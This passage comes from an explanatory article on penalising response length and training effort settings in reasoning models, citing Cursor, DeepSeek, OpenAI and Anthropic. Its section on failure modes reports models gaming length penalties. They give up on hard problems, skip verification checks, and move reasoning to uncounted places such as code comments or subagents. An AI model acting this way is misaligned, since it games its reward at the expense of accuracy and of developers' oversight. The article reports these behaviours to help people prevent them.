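The condition fails when every attempt gets the top score, so GR³ discards those groups. With 0-or-1 rewards, these groups come from prompts that the model gets right on every attempt. GR³ therefore gives the model no incentive to shorten its answers on these prompts, where the solve-rate methods push hardest for shorter ones.

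Rescaling, unlike a penalty that applies only to correct answers, can also work with a reward model's scores, provided that they are never negative. If an answer scored −2, making it longer would move the score towards zero and so raise it. Li and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the score of a reference answer and using the Bradley–Terry formula to convert the difference to a number between 0 and 1. The result is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a voter would prefer the new answer to the reference.

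They trained Qwen3-8B on this reward with and without the rescaling. Arena-Hard-Auto consists of difficult prompts from real users and, like AlpacaEval, uses a judge model.

| Qwen3-8B | Arena-Hard-Auto | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.2, 1,171 tokens | 50.2, 778 tokens |
| Ordinary training | 90.6, 2,343 tokens | 53.5, 1,670 tokens |
| GR³ | 92.8, 1,178 tokens | 55.8, 765 tokens |

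Ordinary training doubled the mean response length on Arena-Hard-Auto. GR³ left it almost unchanged and still raised the score by 15.6 points. The higher score at half the length is convincing because judge models usually score longer responses higher. This suggests that most of the extra text from ordinary training was useless. It is weaker evidence about the trade-off between quality and time, because the penalty may mainly have cancelled the reward model's length bias.

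The method also did well on mathematics, where a program checks the answers and there is no such bias to cancel. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 60.1% on AIME 2024 with 7,923 tokens, against 57.1% with 11,079 after ordinary training. Li and colleagues suggest that long responses spread the learning signal over many tokens that contribute little. On LiveCodeBench, GR³ used about 3,500 fewer tokens but scored slightly lower (41.6% against 42.4%).

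GR³ doesn't penalize length at the rate the engineer would choose. For a correct answer of average length, one more token lowers the reward by about 0.19 divided by the group's average token count. This equals her λ of 0.00009 when the average is about 2,100 tokens. The penalty per token is larger than she would want on prompts with shorter answers and only a tenth of λ when the average is 21,000, even though she waits equally long for another 1,000 tokens in each case.

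### Cursor's curve for coding agents

Composer 2 works as an agent. It searches a codebase, edits files and runs commands, sometimes over hundreds of tool calls (requests to an outside program). One formula has to cover both a one-line fix and a large restructuring of the code. Cursor subtracts this penalty from the reward:

penalty = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) ÷ (k(1−q))

Here x is a weighted sum of the model's effort. It includes the tokens the model writes while thinking, in tool calls and in its final message, the tokens that tools return, the number of tool calls and the number of turns. The constants k and q control how the curve bends. The penalty for the next unit of effort is the slope of the curve, (1 + kx)^(−q).

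With invented values of k = 1 and q = 0.5, the penalty becomes 2(√(1 + x) − 1):

| Effort so far (x) | Price of the next unit | Total penalty | Total at a fixed price of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2 | 3 |
| 99 | 0.1 | 18 | 99 |

Setting q to 0 would give the fixed penalty rate again. As q approaches 1, the penalty's growth approaches a logarithm. When q is above 1, the total penalty can't exceed 1 ÷ (k(q − 1)), however long the model works.

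Cursor justifies the curve by saying that people notice each extra bit of effort more on an easy task that needs a few tool calls than on one that may take hundreds. The curve also keeps long tasks worth completing. Suppose that a correct solution earns 1 and the developer multiplies the penalty by 0.05. A fix that takes 3 units of effort then loses 0.10, and a restructuring that takes 99 units loses 0.90, so both still earn a positive reward. With a fixed penalty of 0.05 per unit, the restructuring would lose 4.95, and the model would do better to give up immediately.

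The evidence on delays only partly supports Cursor's reason. The early seconds of a wait mattered most in WildChat, but the longest waits mattered most on compar:IA. The provider's compute also doesn't get cheaper as a task goes on. A better argument might be that failures on large tasks matter more. If a failed restructuring is ten times as bad as a failed one-line fix, λ should be a tenth as large for the restructuring.

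The penalty curve depends on how much work the model did, not on how much the task required. An agent that has used 99 units on a one-line fix loses only 0.1 for the next unit, the same as an agent 99 units into a large job. Its total penalty is still 18, compared with 2 for an attempt that took 3 units, so training favors the direct attempt. But the penalty is almost the same whether the agent uses 99 units or 104.

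Cursor reports that such penalties taught the model efficient habits, like making several tool calls in parallel. The turn count probably explains the parallel calls, since they save turns without reducing the number of calls. Composer 2 used about as many tokens in total as other models, and it costs less per task mainly because each token is cheaper to produce.

A single deduction at the end also doesn't show the model which steps were wasteful. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* (2026), Cursor trained the successor model, Composer 2.5, with the same recipe and some additions. One addition, described in Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, is to insert a short hint at the point where the model went wrong, then train the model to act the same way without the hint as it would with it. Cursor used this method for problems such as poor coding style and confusing explanations.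 It could presumably also target redundant searches.

Developers can also include completion time in the reward. *Forge*, a description of the Chinese company MiniMax's training system, argues that rewards based only on correctness produce agents that get the right result slowly. Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* explains that the company's reward compares completion time with a reference time and falls as the agent takes longer.

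An agent's running time and token use can change by very different amounts. MiniMax reports that between two versions of its model, tokens per task on a software benchmark fell by 5%, from 3.72 to 3.52 million, while average running time fell by 27%, from 31.3 to 22.8 minutes. It credits improvements such as parallel tool calls. But if the penalty is based on measured time, some attempts will lose reward for delays that the model didn't cause, unless the developer corrects for server load.

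### Which attempts to penalize, and when to start

The expected-cost formula counts the user's waiting time whether the answer is right or wrong, so a penalty that matches it would apply to every attempt. Such a penalty is also the most likely to teach a model to give up. Penalizing only correct answers removes the incentive to give up, but long failed attempts then go unpenalized, and the model may spend its whole budget on problems it can't solve.

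Penalizing only correct answers also moves the pressure to shorten onto easy prompts. Li and colleagues tested an existing method that does this, penalizing correct answers according to how far their length is above or below the group average. Accuracy on AIME 2024 held up at 41.3%, but on the easier MATH500 it fell to 60.5%, compared with 87.2% after ordinary training. Cutting the weight of the penalty from 0.2 to 0.01 raised it only to 76.0%, and the answers were almost as short. The division in GRPO would lead us to expect this. When nearly all the attempts are correct, length is almost the only difference between them, so a small weight has nearly the same effect as a large one.

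When correctness isn't a simple yes or no, the developer needs a quality threshold. The shopping model's designers score each answer with a judge that doesn't receive the length of the reasoning. They compare lengths only if at least two attempts at a prompt pass the threshold and differ in length. If none passes, they train on that prompt for quality alone.

Bonuses for length likewise need to be limited to correct answers. Wu and colleagues used a bonus for long answers on hard prompts. When they tried giving it to wrong answers too, the model wrote much more but didn't become more accurate.

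It is usually safer to add a penalty late. The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* recommends waiting until quality is stable and warns that early results can mislead. With a fixed deduction from the reward, its shopping model went through a phase of answering directly with little visible reasoning, which looked efficient, but as training continued, its answers lost their connection to the shopper's behavior.

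Feng and colleagues apply their penalty from the start but protect the opening of the reasoning. For the first 100 training steps, each attempt begins with text from the original model, taken from its shortest correct answer to that prompt if it has one. This opening is 512 tokens long at first and shrinks steadily to nothing. They tested what happened to a 7-billion-parameter model without each part of the method:

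| Version | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 52.7% | 93.1% |
| No protected opening | 45.6% | 90.2% |
| No scaling by solve rate | 42.5% | 80.2% |

Both parts helped, but the scaling helped more. An opening of 1,024 tokens lowered accuracy on MATH500 to 90.3% because it was long enough to contain short solutions in full, which revealed the answer.

With graded scores, GR³ automatically delays the pressure to shorten responses, because the effect of length is proportional to the score and so stays weak until the answers are good. In the chat experiments, responses grew longer at first and then shorter.

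A developer who uses another form could raise the penalty in steps. *ContextBudget* (2026) offers some support for this, though indirect, because it limits how much text search agents can hold in memory rather than penalizing length. Training stayed stable when the limit shrank gradually from 8,000 to 4,000 tokens, but collapsed when it switched between the two at random.

### Giving up, skipping checks and moving text

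The most common failure is that the model stops reasoning on problems that need it. Feng and colleagues give one example in which a uniform penalty cut the reasoning from 258 tokens to 28, and the answer was wrong. When they removed both the solve-rate scaling and the protected opening, accuracy was 96% on the easiest of MATH500's five difficulty levels and 7% on the hardest.

*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar problem with a fixed penalty for each reasoning step, which severely damaged results on AIME. Dividing a set total penalty evenly among the steps did much better. Weighting the steps unequally gave the same average accuracy and cut the length further, from 4,676 to 3,486 tokens.

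Average accuracy can hide this failure if most of the test prompts are easy. Developers should therefore report accuracy and length separately for each difficulty level, and set the levels in advance using a model trained without the penalty. If the penalized model's solve rates define the levels, the problems it no longer attempts will count as hard.

Checking is easy to cut because most checks confirm an answer that was already right. Feng and colleagues sorted the reasoning on AIME problems into four kinds of step. During training, the share that moved the solution forward rose from 61.5% to 72.5%, while reflection fell from 18.5% to 13.6% and verification from 14.0% to 9.8%. The reasoning also became less than half as long, so the total amount of checking fell much more than its share did.

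Feng and colleagues take this to mean that the model dropped redundant doubts, and its steady accuracy supports that interpretation. Wu and colleagues found less favorable results with two other length penalties. After ordinary training, 94.6% of responses on AIME contained words such as "double-check", compared with 89.8% and 86.9% with the penalties. Responses containing such words were also correct less often with the penalties (19.0% and 16.3%) than after ordinary training (22.7%). With CODA, both percentages stayed close to those for ordinary training.

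Benchmarks probably understate the harm from skipped checks. On AIME every wrong answer loses one point, but an engineer might lose a day to a rare bug that a test run would have caught. If the reward penalizes length or compute and treats all mistakes alike, the model will learn to skip checks that seldom change the result. Developers can protect important checks by rewarding them directly, for example by requiring a coding agent to run the tests before it finishes.

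A model can also lower its penalty by moving text to where it isn't counted. If the penalty covers only reasoning tokens, the model can do its thinking in the visible answer, and the user then has to read it. If the penalty covers only the main agent's tokens, the model can pass the work to subagents.

Cursor saw Composer 2 start to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments. It doesn't attribute this to the length penalty, and lists it among several unexpected behaviors that it watched for and sometimes corrected with additional rewards. Moving reasoning into comments wouldn't obviously have avoided the penalty, because the model writes comments through tool calls, and x includes those tokens. It could still have reduced the penalty if tool-call tokens had a lower weight than thinking tokens. The simplest protection is to count all the text that a model produces, and to use different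 weights only where the cost to the user or provider differs.

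## Training and testing an effort setting

A model trained with a single length penalty makes the same trade-off between length and accuracy for all users, whether or not they are waiting for the answer. An effort setting lets them choose the trade-off. A developer could train a separate model for each level, but it is simpler to train one model under several penalties and tell it which one applies to each prompt.

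The Chinese company DeepSeek published its method for doing this in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the technical report on the model it launched in September 2026. The report gives the formula for the penalty, an argument for its shape and the results at different levels.

### One model, several token prices

The effort value is a number b from 1 to 100. It stands in a line at the start of the system prompt (the instructions that come before the user's message), which also explains that higher values ask for more thorough reasoning. In training, the model makes several attempts at each prompt at each of a few effort values, and the reward for every attempt includes this term:

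length term = −min(C_max, k(b) × ℓ ÷ L_norm)

Here ℓ is the number of reasoning tokens, L_norm is a reference length and C_max is the largest possible deduction. The coefficient k(b) sets the token price, which falls as effort rises:

k(b) = k0 × e^(−(b − b_min) ÷ τ)

The coefficient of the token penalty is k0 at b_min, the lowest effort value used in training. The constant τ controls how fast the coefficient falls as b rises. With an invented τ of 25, raising b by 25 cuts the coefficient to 37% of its previous value, and raising b by 50 cuts it to 14%.

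The algorithm compares each attempt only with other attempts at the same prompt and the same effort value. Suppose b_min is 25, k0 is 0.6 and L_norm is 10,000 tokens, and the model solves a problem in 4,000 tokens on one attempt and 12,000 on another. At effort 25 the two attempts lose 0.24 and 0.72, so training strongly favours the shorter one. At effort 100 they lose 0.01 and 0.04, so training favours it only slightly. If the algorithm pooled all the attempts, the 12,000-token solution at effort 100 would outscore the 4,000-token solution at effort 25. Training would then reward the model for being given a high effort value, which it doesn't choose.

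As long as C_max is below 1, a correct answer of any length scores higher than an instant wrong one, which isn't true with an uncapped token penalty. But once an attempt reaches the cap, further tokens add no penalty, so the model has no incentive to stop, even at low effort. With a cap of 0.5, that happens after about 8,300 tokens at effort 25 and 22,700 at effort 50.

### Why length grows in even steps

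The exponential makes the setting behave roughly like a dial, on which each step adds about the same number of tokens. DeepSeek argues for this from the rule that a model should keep thinking until the next token costs more than it adds. Suppose the benefit of more thinking fades exponentially:

gain in solve probability from the next token = a × e^(−ℓ ÷ s)

The constants a and s depend on the problem. A large s means that the benefit fades slowly. Setting this gain equal to the token price, k(b) ÷ L_norm, and solving for ℓ gives the preferred length:

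preferred length = s × ln(a × L_norm ÷ k0) + (s ÷ τ) × (b − b_min)

The first part doesn't depend on b, and the second grows linearly with b. To see why, suppose s is 5,000 tokens and τ is 25. Every extra 5,000 tokens reduce the value of the next token to 37% of what it was, and every 25 steps of effort reduce the penalty per token by the same factor. The two therefore stay equal if 25 steps of effort add 5,000 tokens. The table continues this invented example for a problem that the model would solve 82% of the time with unlimited thinking.

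| Effort | Deduction for 10,000 tokens | Preferred length | Chance of solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.60 | 5,000 tokens | 52% |
| 50 | 0.22 | 10,000 tokens | 71% |
| 75 | 0.08 | 15,000 tokens | 78% |
| 100 | 0.03 | 20,000 tokens | 81% |

Each step up in effort adds the same number of tokens, but the first step raises accuracy by 19 points and the last by 3.

The slope also depends on the problem. If s were 20,000, each step in the table would add 20,000 tokens instead of 5,000. So the same effort value can produce a short answer to one prompt and a very long one to another, without anyone measuring how hard either prompt is.

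DeepSeek presents this as a local approximation and lists reasons why real lengths may not follow the line. The effort instruction can change the model's whole approach to a problem, and agents take different numbers of turns. Normalizing rewards within each group can also change the strength of the training signal, which could matter a lot on easy prompts. If the algorithm divided by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, training would favor shorter outputs just as strongly at effort 100 as at effort 25 when all the attempts in a group were correct.

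### What the extra tokens bought

Raising the effort value from 25 to 100 multiplied output tokens by about 2.5 and improved all three of DeepSeek's headline results:

| Test | Effort 25 | Effort 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of eight reasoning benchmarks | 67.1% | 76.3% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (software engineering) | 66.0% | 74.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 82.4% | 90.6% |

Effort values between 60 and 80 achieved most of the gain with less than half the tokens used at 100. The last step up to 100 made agents' runs 1.6 to 1.8 times as long for very little improvement. This is a steeper increase than linear growth would produce. If a run grew linearly to 2.5 times its length between 25 and 100, going from 75 to 100 would lengthen it by only a quarter.

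More than half of the 9-point average gain across the eight reasoning benchmarks comes from MathArena Apex, a set of very hard competition problems, where accuracy rose from 25.3% to 65.6%. A shortlist of similar problems gained 11.5 points, and the other six benchmarks gained fewer than 4 on average. GPQA, the graduate-level science test, gained only 1.3 points, although output tokens at least doubled on it, as they did on every benchmark.

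The response lengths do fit the idea that raising a single effort setting lengthens responses more on harder problems. Average responses grew from 4,600 to 11,400 tokens on AIME 2026 and from 29,100 to 86,100 on MathArena Apex. The same change in effort added about eight times as many tokens on MathArena Apex, the harder test.

The evidence that accuracy rises smoothly with effort is weaker for coding agents. The main text of *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes accuracy as rising steadily with effort on software engineering tasks. An appendix repeats the two agent tests with three harnesses (a harness is the software that gives a model its tools and runs its commands). Token use rose at every effort step in all six combinations of test and harness, but accuracy had plateaus and dips in most of them. With Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, the accuracy curve on DeepSWE was nearly flat. With DeepSeek's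 own minimal harness, accuracy started lowest, and both accuracy and token use grew the most. An accuracy curve measured in one harness may therefore be a poor predictor of the curve in another.

DeepSeek's public service offers three presets, low, high and max, with effort values of 50, 75 and 100. The company trained the model on only a limited number of values but found that values between those produced intermediate lengths, so it can change a preset's value without retraining the model.

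### Letting the model decide whether to think

Earlier training methods had the user specify a length. L1, a small model that Aggarwal and Welleck introduced in 2025, was instructed to think for a given number of tokens, and one version lost reward in proportion to how far it missed that number in either direction. Specifying a length makes the cost and response time predictable, but the user has to guess how many tokens a question needs. An effort value instead sets the penalty for each token, and the model determines how much thinking is worth that penalty.

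A model can also make the whole choice without any instruction. Shim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When2Think*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics to choose between answering directly and reasoning first. Before training, a reference model attempts every problem several times, which gives a solve rate and an average length for each. A wrong answer gets no bonus. A correct direct answer gets a full efficiency bonus, and a correct answer with reasoning gets this share of it:

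share of bonus = e^(−0.9 × solve rate × tokens ÷ average tokens)

On a problem that the reference model always solves, a correct answer of average length keeps 41% of the bonus, so a correct answer without reasoning can earn much more. On a problem that it solves one time in eight, an average-length correct answer keeps 89%, so a direct answer would gain little even if it were right. On its own, a reasoning model would rarely answer directly, so the researchers force it to do so in half of the training attempts and correct for this when they update the model.

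The trained model reasoned on about 20% of attempts at the easiest level of MATH500, on more than 70% at the hardest, and always on AIME problems. Shim and colleagues stress that it beat the original model on AIME 2024 by 10 points with 28% fewer tokens, but it compares less favorably with other trained versions. Accuracy percentages give the share of problems that a model solved at least once in three attempts. GSM-Plus consists of altered school mathematics problems.

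| Model | GSM-Plus | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.4%, 590 tokens | 46.0%, 14,195 tokens |
| DeepScaleR-Preview, trained on the same problems | 85.4%, 1,358 tokens | 58.0%, 8,473 tokens |
| When2Think, always reasoning | 86.8%, 1,652 tokens | 57.3%, 10,046 tokens |
| When2Think | 85.7%, 1,052 tokens | 56.0%, 10,236 tokens |

Most of the accuracy gain on AIME seems to come from further training on mathematics, since DeepScaleR-Preview did about as well with fewer tokens. Choosing whether to reason helped on the school problems, where it cut token use by over a third and lowered accuracy by about a point. A 7-billion-parameter version used more tokens than before on AIME, which may be right for hard problems.

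A model like this can learn to recognize easy problems, but it can't detect whether the user is in a hurry, and the developer fixed its trade-off between speed and accuracy in training. Commercial models combine adapting to difficulty with an effort setting. OpenAI tells developers that its models use fewer tokens on simple tasks at any effort level, and Anthropic describes effort as a signal rather than a strict token budget. At lower levels, Claude can skip thinking on simple problems but still thinks about difficult ones.

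### Drawing the curve for each kind of task

To measure the effect of each effort level, a developer runs the same tasks at every level and records accuracy, tokens, cost and waiting time. The developer needs to plot the results separately for each kind of task, because an average can hide differences between them. For example, someone who saw only the average over DeepSeek's eight benchmarks would think high effort was worthwhile on science questions, but nearly all of the gain came from other kinds of task.

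In September 2026 Anthropic published results for its models at different effort settings in *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* (Martin, 2026). On the 50 hardest tasks of FrontierCode, a coding benchmark, Claude Fable 5 scored 11.5% at low effort for $5.35 a task and 30.9% at max for $19.00. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the newer Claude Fable 5.1 went from about 53% at low effort to 61% at max, while the cost per question rose from $0.30 to $2.23. The final step up to max added half a point, which is within the variation between runs, and increased the cost by 46%.

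The extra cost divided by the extra accuracy is the cost of avoiding one mistake. This calculation treats each score as the share of tasks done correctly and ignores waiting time.

| Step up in effort | Extra accuracy | Extra cost | Worthwhile if a mistake costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, expert questions, low to max | 8 points | $1.93 | About $24 |
| Fable 5.1, expert questions, last step to max | 0.5 points | $0.70 | About $140, if the gain is real |
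| Fable 5, hard coding tasks, low to max | 19.4 points | $13.65 | About $70 |

Avoiding a mistake costs more in coding than on expert questions, even though the coding curve is steeper, because each coding task costs so much more to run. Where a curve flattens therefore matters less than whether the next step costs less than the mistakes it prevents. The first two rows show why a developer should work this out for each step separately. The last part of the jump from low to max costs more than it is worth to almost anyone, even though the whole jump looks reasonable at $24.

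The test has to be hard enough to separate the levels. Saxton (2026), in *Effort is not a difficulty setting*, gave one model a piece of code with eight planted faults and a set of ten mathematics and counting problems, three times each at low, medium and high effort. All 18 runs got full marks, and high effort took about 50% longer than low effort on the code. Saxton recognizes that this shows only that both tasks were easy for the model. It is more informative when accuracy stays flat across effort levels while the model still gets many answers wrong. Martin takes that as a sign that something other than the amount of thinking is limiting accuracy, such as missing information.

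An output limit can distort the curve in the opposite direction. Reasoning tokens count towards the limit, so a model that thinks for longer may reach it before writing an answer. OpenAI warns that customers can pay for a response with no visible text, and recommends that they reserve at least 25,000 tokens when they start. If a developer keeps the limit that worked at low effort, high effort will look less accurate than it is.

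Waiting time is the hardest of the four to measure fairly, because it depends on how busy the servers are. When DeepSeek trained teams of agents to work quickly, it calculated the wait instead of timing it. The method maps which steps had to wait for which others, calculates the time for each step using fixed speeds for tokens and measured times for tools, and adds up the times along the longest chain of dependent steps. This makes runs from different days comparable, though a developer with a deadline should also measure real waits under normal traffic.

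### When more effort doesn't help

The best-known evidence that higher effort can lower quality comes from the company FutureSearch. In *Higher effort settings in LLMs can reduce accuracy*, Mühlbacher (2026) compared effort levels on more than 150 web research tasks, such as finding datasets and checking facts.

| Model | Score, low and high effort | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
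| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.9%, 54.8% | $0.31, $0.46 | 413 s, 375 s |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.1%, 55.0% | $0.24, $0.55 | 159 s, 461 s |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 49.9%, 47.9% | $0.05, $0.14 | 390 s, 631 s |
| GPT-5 | 49.6%, 48.1% | $0.25, $0.39 | 526 s, 582 s |

Mühlbacher stresses that GPT-5's score fell at each step up in effort, with 48.6% at medium, and calls the total drop 3 points, although the published scores differ by only 1.5. The comparison has no error bars. If each task were scored as right or wrong and two effort levels disagreed on one task in ten, the margin of error on the difference would be about 5 points. Three levels with no real difference between them would also come out in falling order one time in six. The results are good evidence that high effort helped little on these tasks, but they don't establish that it made the answers worse.

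Even the one clear improvement may not be worthwhile. High effort gave Claude Opus 4.6 another 1.9 points but added $0.31 and 302 seconds. If nobody is waiting, that is worthwhile when a mistake costs more than about $16. If the engineer is waiting, at $0.02 a second, the delay adds $6.04 and the threshold rises to about $330. Effort also isn't a reliable guide to the wait on research tasks, because two of the four models took less time at a higher level, Claude Opus 4.5 at high effort and GPT-5 at medium effort (469 seconds). All four models have successors, so a developer should repeat the test before relying on any of these numbers.

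Mühlbacher's explanation is that web research depends on finding information, so a model with a larger allowance doubts good early findings and follows up marginal sources. Martin describes the same failure and agrees that deliberation helps only while there is still evidence to find. This explanation is plausible, but neither gives data that would distinguish it from other causes. In Barazandeh and colleagues' laboratory decisions, accuracy stopped improving after low effort, which shows that the gains can also stop early when no searching is involved.

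Developers learn more from comparing results task by task than from comparing averages. If high effort fixes 12 answers and spoils 10, the average barely changes, but the 10 may have something in common. A developer can read them to see whether the model abandoned a correct answer, buried it in qualifications or hit the output limit. If the spoiled answers come from one kind of task, the developer can lower the effort for that kind only.

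A developer who tests an effort setting with a prompt written for older models may blame the setting for extra work caused by the prompt. Martin found that old instructions such as "verify twice" made Claude Opus 5 look up the same order again on every refund. Removing such instructions from a set of customer support prompts cut the cost of running Opus 5.5 by 9% and raised accuracy by about 2 points.

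Setting effort too low causes failures that are harder to notice. According to Martin, the model may answer from the first search result instead of the third and skip a check that it would normally run. The answer still looks finished. Anthropic similarly warns that Claude Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a search or stop early at low effort when it has a long agent prompt. Tests of agents should therefore record which checks the agent ran as well as whether its answer was right.

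Some of these failures can be fixed without raising effort. In one of Martin's tests, an automated search for cheaper settings moved a customer support system to Claude Sonnet 5 at low effort, and accuracy fell from 98.9% to 88.9%. Adding prompt rules for the cases it got wrong brought accuracy back to 98.9%. On 14 tickets that the search hadn't used, the final version scored 90.5%, against 78.6% for the original setup with Claude Opus 4.8 at high effort, and cost about a fifth as much. The difference in accuracy is fewer than two tickets, so the evidence is much stronger for the saving than for the improvement in accuracy.

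### Why "high" means different things

Providers choose what each effort level means, so the same name can stand for different amounts of effort even on one model. On DeepSeek's service, low, high and max stand for 50, 75 and 100. vLLM is open-source software that companies use to run open models on their own machines, and its guide to running DeepSeek's model, *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, sets low, high, xhigh and max at 25, 50, 75 and 100. Low effort on DeepSeek's service is therefore high effort in vLLM, and a company that moved from the service to vLLM and kept the setting "high" would get less thinking. vLLM advises such users to send the number instead.

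The same effort number can also produce outputs of a different length after further training. DeepSeek replaced its model's weights on October 17, 2026, and reported better scores and shorter outputs. The effort scale still ran from 1 to 100, but the old token counts no longer applied. The formula suggests why, since the preferred length depends on how quickly a model's benefit from thinking fades, and further training changes that even if the token penalties stay the same.

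The gap between model generations at the same effort setting can be a whole level or more. Anthropic rates Claude Sonnet 5 at medium effort as comparable to Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high, and says Claude Sonnet 5.5's levels produce different amounts of thinking from Sonnet 5's. Martin reports that Claude Fable 5.1 at low effort matched Fable 5 at high on Cursor's coding benchmark for a third of the cost. Part of the saving came from lower charges for rereading stored prompts, but Fable 5.1 would still have cost about 40% less at Fable 5's prices.

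Providers give different advice on choosing an effort level when switching models. Anthropic recommends testing every level again for its recent models. OpenAI tells developers moving to GPT-6 to keep their current level where the new model supports it. For the earlier move to GPT-5.6, it suggested using the current level as a baseline and then trying one level lower. OpenAI's approach requires fewer tests, but it may miss a level two steps down that is just as accurate. Testing every level is more work up front, but it lets developers match the old model on what matters most for their product, such as accuracy or the longest waits.

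## Choosing the default effort and who decides

After a developer has measured the benefits and drawbacks of each effort level, a level still has to be chosen for every request. A router or the model itself can choose automatically, the developer can set a default that users can change, or users can choose each time they ask a question. OpenAI and Anthropic have both changed their approach since August 2025. Users of both companies' products complained about long waits, and the companies responded by reducing how much their models think. OpenAI has mostly kept its cuts, while Anthropic reversed its main one within five weeks.

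### Three ways to choose

The engineer's fast answers are right 70% of the time and her medium answers 85%, averaged over all her questions. Suppose half of those questions are easy and half are hard. The dollar amounts below are the expected cost of mistakes, at $5 each, and waiting, at $0.02 per second. They exclude compute.

| Option | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, 3 s | 95% correct, $0.31 | 45% correct, $2.81 |
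| Medium, 20 s | 96% correct, $0.60 | 74% correct, $1.70 |

She does best with fast answers to the easy questions and medium answers to the hard ones. How close she gets to that depends on who chooses:

| Way of choosing | Cost of 100 questions |
|---|---|
| Fast every time | $156.00 |
| Medium every time | $115.00 |
| Router that is always right | $100.50 |
| Router that is wrong one time in ten | $107.50 |
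| Her own choice, always right, taking 5 s each time | $110.50 |

A good default gets her about three quarters of the possible saving. A router improves on it only if it is wrong less than about a fifth of the time. A fast answer to a hard question costs her $1.11 more than a medium one, while a medium answer to an easy question costs only $0.29 more than a fast one, so the router should favour medium effort when a question's difficulty is unclear. Choosing the effort herself is worthwhile only if she can tell which questions are hard and takes less than about 7 seconds to choose.

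Nobody has all the information needed to choose the effort level. A router can estimate from the prompt how hard a coding question is, but usually not whether the code is for a throwaway script or a payment system. The engineer knows what the code is for, but not how much accuracy each effort level adds. This favors the combination that commercial models already use, in which the user sets the effort level and the model adapts to the difficulty.

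Users can also choose in the middle of a request. ChatGPT has had an "Answer now" button that stops the thinking and answers immediately. Pressing it may well be the right decision, since someone who has waited two minutes knows more about the wait than they did at the start. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* therefore seems too harsh in dismissing the button as useful only for engagement figures and advising anyone who wants a good answer to ignore it.

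### ChatGPT's router and its removal

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, a router took over most of the choice in ChatGPT, sending each prompt either to a fast model or to a slower reasoning model. Paying users could still select the reasoning model by hand. The main changes since then, from OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, are these:

| Date | Change | Users affected |
|---|---|---|
| August 7, 2025 | Router introduced | All plans, in stages |
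| August 12, 2025 | Choice of Auto, Fast or Thinking | GPT-5 users |
| September 17, 2025 | Default thinking time lowered from Extended to Standard | Plus |
| December 11, 2025 | Automatic switching removed | Free and Go |
| January 10 and February 3, 2026 | Standard thinking time reduced | GPT-5.2 Thinking users |
| June 10, 2026 | Levels renamed Instant, Medium, High and Extra High | Plus and Pro |
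| September 14, 2026 | Automatic switching removed | Plus and Pro |

Three days after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share among subscribers to Plus, a paid plan, from 7% to 24%. Willison (2025) remarks that the earlier figures show how few people had used the old menu to pick a stronger model.

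Other things had changed besides the router. According to Dataconomy's *OpenAI now gives all GPT-5 users more reasoning power* (2025), Altman gave these figures to explain why OpenAI was raising its limits on reasoning, and higher limits would increase use. A heavily publicised new model must also have made people curious. The figures count people rather than questions, and they don't show whether the additional thinking improved answers.

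The router also made mistakes, and Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI had to fix it after a wave of complaints. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist who has studied routers, told the magazine he believed GPT-5's router sometimes sent parts of one query to different models, though he couldn't confirm it. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* reports that OpenAI soon brought back manual modes and that Altman predicted "most users will want Auto".

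Four months later, OpenAI removed Auto for free users and for subscribers to Go, its cheapest paid plan. These users then got the fast model unless they selected Thinking from a menu. OpenAI described this as a way to maximize choice, although it removed the option of automatic selection. If free users went back to selecting reasoning as rarely as before, the number getting it on a given day would have fallen by at least six-sevenths.

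The reported reason for removing the router was a drop in daily active users. The Decoder relays a WIRED article in which a source familiar with the matter said the router had caused the drop because reasoning models could take minutes to answer. OpenAI told WIRED that free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience, and that it might bring the router back once the technology improved. Reasoning also costs OpenAI more, so the removal saved money, whether or not that was the aim.

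Even if the source is right, daily use is a poor measure of whether the router helped. Users notice a wait sooner than a mistake, so daily use will tend to favor speed even where they would have been better off waiting.

Users in acute distress are unlikely to choose a thinking level well. The router had been sending messages that showed such distress to reasoning models, and The Decoder lists the loss of this safeguard as a drawback of the December change. But in October OpenAI had already begun sending these messages to GPT-5 Instant, which it said handled them equally well and responded faster. When OpenAI ended automatic switching for Plus and Pro in September 2026, it kept the ability to switch for safety purposes and gave no reason for ending the rest.

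### Shorter thinking under the same name

OpenAI also reduced how long its reasoning models thought by default. In September 2025 it added a setting for thinking time, saying that some users found GPT-5 Thinking too slow. It made the lower Standard level the default for Plus subscribers, who had been getting the level it now called Extended.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe two further reductions to the Standard level itself. OpenAI made one in January 2026 after observing that users preferred faster responses, and a smaller one in February "based on testing". It says such changes follow ongoing experiments on the balance between quality and speed, but it gives no figures for either. Users may prefer speed, but without knowing what the experiments measured, outsiders can't tell whether users accepted less accurate answers or didn't notice them.

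The January change also shortened Extended by accident, and OpenAI didn't restore it until February 4. For 25 days, people who had asked for more thinking got less of it under the same label. Response times vary so much between questions that users can hardly detect such a change, but the provider can easily detect it by tracking the average number of reasoning tokens at each level.

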